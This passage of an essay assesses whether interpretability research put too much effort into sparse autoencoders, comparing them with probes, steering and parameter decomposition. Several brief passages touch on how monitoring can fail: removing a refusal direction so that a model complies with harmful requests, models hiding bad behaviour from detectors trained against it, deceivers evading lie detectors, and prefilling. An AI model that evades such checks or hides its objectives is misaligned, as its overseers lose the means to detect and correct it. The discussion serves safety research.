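| Reading a model's written reasoning | Only partly | Models that reason at length became common later |
| Parameter decomposition | No | Researchers had yet to develop the method |

Probes were arguably the most neglected method. They were old, easy to train and needed little compute, yet the DeepMind team was surprised in 2025 by how well a probe could detect harmful intent. If many people had been testing probes on such problems, the result would have been less surprising. Steering was less neglected. In 2024, researchers including members of the DeepMind team found, without an SAE, a single direction that largely controlled whether a chat model refused a request. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests.

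Data-based methods change or examine the text instead of the model's internals. The retrospective recommends them when researchers already know what they want to study, since they can build a dataset that isolates it. These methods can also fail, and some projects have combined them with work on internals. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, for example, worked on the case where every training example contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. After several failed attempts, they kept a model from learning the cue by deleting the corresponding directions from its activations during training.

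Parameter decomposition is a more ambitious alternative. It tries to split a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components mattering for any one input. For instance, a layer that doubles the first entry of its input and triples the second is the sum of a component that only doubles the first entry and one that only triples the second. On the input (1, 0), only the first component matters. Each component should correspond to something the network does, whereas an SAE's latents are supposed to correspond to things the network represents. The method might therefore capture some of the tacit knowledge that Lewis Smith thought a catalogue of features would miss.

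Sharkey's group took up parameter decomposition after giving up on SAEs. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes the group's decision to abandon SAEs to its theoretical views about the nature of concepts in language models. The first parameter decomposition methods appeared in 2025, so nobody could have joined that work two years earlier. Someone might have invented parameter decomposition sooner if fewer people had been working on SAEs. But the people who developed it had spent years finding out what was wrong with SAEs, so SAE research may have sped up its development instead of delaying it.

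Simple methods also provide useful work for only a limited number of researchers. If one pair of prompts gives a good steering direction, putting another 50 people on steering might add very little. A critic of the investment in SAEs has to argue that there were enough important problems to use simple methods on, and the supply of those problems has grown as models have improved. The retrospective says it is now much easier to have a large impact by studying models that reason at length than by studying SAEs, partly because fewer people have tried. That opportunity barely existed when Anthropic was training its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

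The clearest missed opportunity in 2024 was to test SAEs against these methods sooner. DeepMind's comparison used fewer than 9,000 prompts, an open model and mostly public SAEs, so a small team could have run something similar soon after Gemma Scope's release. In the worked example, the test was the best investment available because everyone else could use its result to decide what to do next.

### Spillovers

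SAE research also produced benefits that don't depend on how good the dictionaries are, such as trained researchers and tools. If each person on the long shot produces 0.3 units more of these benefits than they would on steady work, the field should put 25 people on it instead of 18. Only the difference counts, because any research programme produces some benefits of this kind.

The training that researchers got from SAE work is harder to count as a benefit than it seems. The DeepMind team says that interpretability researchers' skills have transferred well to other safety problems, particularly their experience in working with a model's internals and testing explanations when the right answer isn't known. But people could have learned the same skills by studying probes or circuits. The benefit is larger if SAEs drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, as the free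 dictionaries and well-defined problems may well have done. Someone who spent a year raising a reconstruction score also presumably got less practice in explaining a model's behavior than someone who used an SAE to investigate it.

The open tools have helped critics as well as supporters. Kantamneni and colleagues and the AxBench team both used Gemma Scope, so the public release of its dictionaries made their weaknesses easier to find. The tools will also save time for anyone who still wants to use SAEs, though this will matter little to someone who doubts that SAEs are useful.

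The largest spillover from SAE research is probably the later methods that built on it. Circuit tracing uses transcoders, which developed from SAEs, and natural language autoencoders kept the idea of reconstructing activations from a readable intermediate form. The retrospective recommends circuit tracing as a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders. Researchers might have developed these methods without SAEs, but the connection is direct enough that an estimate of the return on SAE research should include some of their value.

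### Gao's case for ambition

A few days after the DeepMind team's retrospective, Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4, publicly defended the goal the team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao argues that researchers should still try to fully understand how neural networks work, and gives two reasons why this is worth more than the quicker returns from simpler methods.

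One reason to understand a model is that this can settle questions its behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming against its developers. Gao compares this to finding a bug in a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values at a time, but each run provides only a little information and may mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's state directly, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

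The other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao likens relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Someone who understands the cause of the problem is more likely to know which changes will bring it back.

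Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use it to predict when the feature should be active, replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones, and see whether the model's performance suffers. To test an explanation of a circuit, they can disrupt everything that it treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour survives. On the strictest versions of these tests, every existing method scores exactly zero, so there is plenty of room for progress. Gao wants the field to reward rigour more, because researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests when a result that meets a higher standard may look no more impressive than an older one that met a lower standard.

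As evidence of progress, Gao compares earlier and recent explanations of simple behaviours. The explanation in a well-known 2022 study used more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Those heads have more than 1,500 channels in total, 64 in each, and the explanation left out other parts of the model entirely. OpenAI's recent explanations of behaviours of roughly similar complexity use about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one in a day. But the OpenAI team trained new models to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. Gao thinks it should be possible to extend the technique to existing models.

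This is a good argument for keeping some people on ambitious work, but not for SAEs in particular. Gao's main example is closer to the first approach in *Toy Models of Superposition*, training models that are easier to understand from the start. Gao's other suggestions include circuit tracing, parameter decomposition and a variant of SAEs. Someone could accept the whole argument and still conclude that too many people worked on standard SAEs, leaving too few for the other ambitious ideas.

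One reader of Gao's post doubted that full understanding was possible, because an AI system contains more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated the answer. Partial explanations are also hard to verify. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the disabled part look less important than it was. The reader still wanted most of these projects to continue, and suspected that the practical disagreement with Gao was small.

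Another reader thought that simple methods would eventually reach a limit. If developers train a model to reduce a signal they use to detect bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause. The reader considered a research plan promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its current results looked very limited.

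Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but describes research as making "big bets with big payoffs". In the worked example, this means valuing the breakthrough at far more than 500 units. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about the odds and writes that multiple recent breakthroughs convinced him that the field is on the right track towards something like a highly precise MRI scan of a model. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* sets a lower bar, arguing that interpretability would be worth the investment even if it helped only with powerful systems that come before superintelligence. People who hold these views should want more interpretability researchers than a sceptic would, but these views don't determine how many of those researchers should work on SAEs.

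### Curiosity and breakthroughs

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, replied to the DeepMind team in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), which uses the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, to represent pragmatic research. By 1600 they were making spectacle lenses, which let people with poor eyesight keep reading and working. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own the following year and improved its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. Venice's senators doubled his salary after he showed them that it could reveal ships long before the naked eye could see them.

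Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, though doing so had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau believes AI offers a similar opportunity, because for the first time people can take apart and examine a second example of intelligence. Bau wants researchers to use that chance to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical value.

A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious. He had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time, including whether the Earth went round the Sun, and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and revised the text to say more about this.

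Galileo's story supports SAE research in one way, since he worked on the telescope before he knew what he would find with it. But a stronger telescope clearly lets its user see more, and Galileo could check what he saw against ships that later came into view. The DeepMind team complained that nobody knew what a better SAE reconstruction score would let anyone see. We also remember Galileo more easily than the people who spent years on instruments that revealed nothing, so we can't judge from his success how many people should make such attempts.

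A commenter on the DeepMind post, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, went further and argued that the team's way of choosing projects would steer people away from breakthroughs. The team recommends starting with a theory of change (an account of how a project would help advanced AI go well) and prefers work that should bring benefits within about ten years. The commenter thought it was nearly impossible to give such an account of the most important discoveries in advance. In his view, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before working out their theories. He added that if they had considered only plans that would succeed within a decade, the urgency might have kept them from discovering anything.

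In an exchange with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, Ngo distinguished scientific work, which aims at a fundamental understanding of intelligence, from engineering work, which makes models safer without that understanding. Ngo worried that pragmatic interpretability would move from science to engineering, and might then drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Shah replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can greatly reduce the risks from AI. Ngo considers interpretability one of very few robustly good areas of AI safety, but doesn't think everyone is doomed without a deep theory of intelligence.

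The argument from breakthroughs supports some undirected research, but people who make it can still think that interpretability has had too much attention. A commenter on an earlier essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also cites Galileo, and adds that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. The commenter nevertheless accepts that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, given how many junior researchers' projects were about it.

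The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, though its members disagree about how much of it there should be. Its answer to objections like Ngo's is that the next person to choose a project should probably choose something more pragmatic, because many researchers find curiosity-driven work most appealing and the team therefore expects the field to have too much of it. The team would still like ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several. The same reasoning applies in the worked example, where the field does best with 18 people on the long shot, so the fortieth should do something else.

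This answer depends on the team's impression that curious people are in oversupply, which it does not support with a count. It also assumes that researchers can tell when to leave a fruitless project. The team recommends setting a time limit on free exploration, then looking for some objective evidence that the findings matter and consciously deciding whether to continue. It often aims for a limit of two weeks but allows more time for slower kinds of research.

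Much SAE research in 2024 doesn't fit either side's ideal well. Its main scores lacked the link to a practical goal that the pragmatists want, and raising a score on a standard trade-off is not what Bau and Ngo mean by curiosity. In the same exchange, Ngo criticised the wider field of AI for setting aside the study of thinking to optimise measures that are easier to read. Defenders of open-ended science could therefore agree that the field put too much effort into SAE design, while rejecting the DeepMind team's remedy.

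### Misleading proxies and overcorrection

Proxy tasks can mislead people too. The retrospective warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to become less reliable once people optimise for them. For example, a lie detector could get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team recommends repeatedly asking how a task might differ from the real goal, and replacing the task when it stops being useful.

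Some of the team's favourite examples have this problem. In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, investigators received a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. The team doubts that these methods would work on a real hidden objective, though it still thinks people learned something from the study. One commenter made a similar point about prefilling, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Prefilling may work well now only because current models don't check for it. Methods that examine a model's internals could work less well than prefilling today and still be the better choice for future models.

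Yogesh argues more broadly in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but have to compete on the same scores as methods that skip that work. The research that survives is then whatever improves the score, which may not help people understand the model. Lindsey is also wary of focusing too much on objective tasks, and finds them more useful for checking a result at the end than for guiding the research. Researchers supervised by Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chat model is before finding a direction that seemed to represent it. Only then did they have a clear task, which was to test whether strengthening this direction made models harder to jailbreak. If they had insisted on a task from the beginning, the project might have produced nothing.

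These objections reduce the value of testing without removing it. Suppose the test in the worked example always rejects an unworkable idea but also rejects a workable one half the time. It still raises the next year's expected value from about 112 to about 122, while running it gives up 5 in value. But after a rejection, the chance that the long shot is workable has fallen only from 10% to about 5%, and the field should keep six people on it rather than move everyone off it.

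Garriga-Alonso believes this is how people reacted to SAEs, and argues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that SAEs already work fairly well. Many of the concepts they find make sense, and many simple concepts have a latent that predicts them. SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in a model's activations, but researchers studying a circuit can treat the unexplained part as a component of its own. If that component matters a lot, they know the SAE has missed something relevant.

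Garriga-Alonso also expects SAEs to improve. The automatic descriptions of latents should get better as language models do. Someone might find a more accurate account of how models represent concepts than the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and build it into the design of SAEs. Researchers could also let an SAE use earlier tokens to select which latents to activate, or train that selection with reinforcement learning.

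The case for patience is reasonable, but there is little evidence that the field as a whole overcorrected. Researchers have continued to publish many SAE studies, and Google DeepMind itself later released Gemma Scope 2. Garriga-Alonso may be right that some specialists became too dismissive, and newcomers who listened to them may have avoided a subject where they could have done good work. But small groups could test each idea for better SAEs on its own, using public models, without making SAEs the field's main project again.
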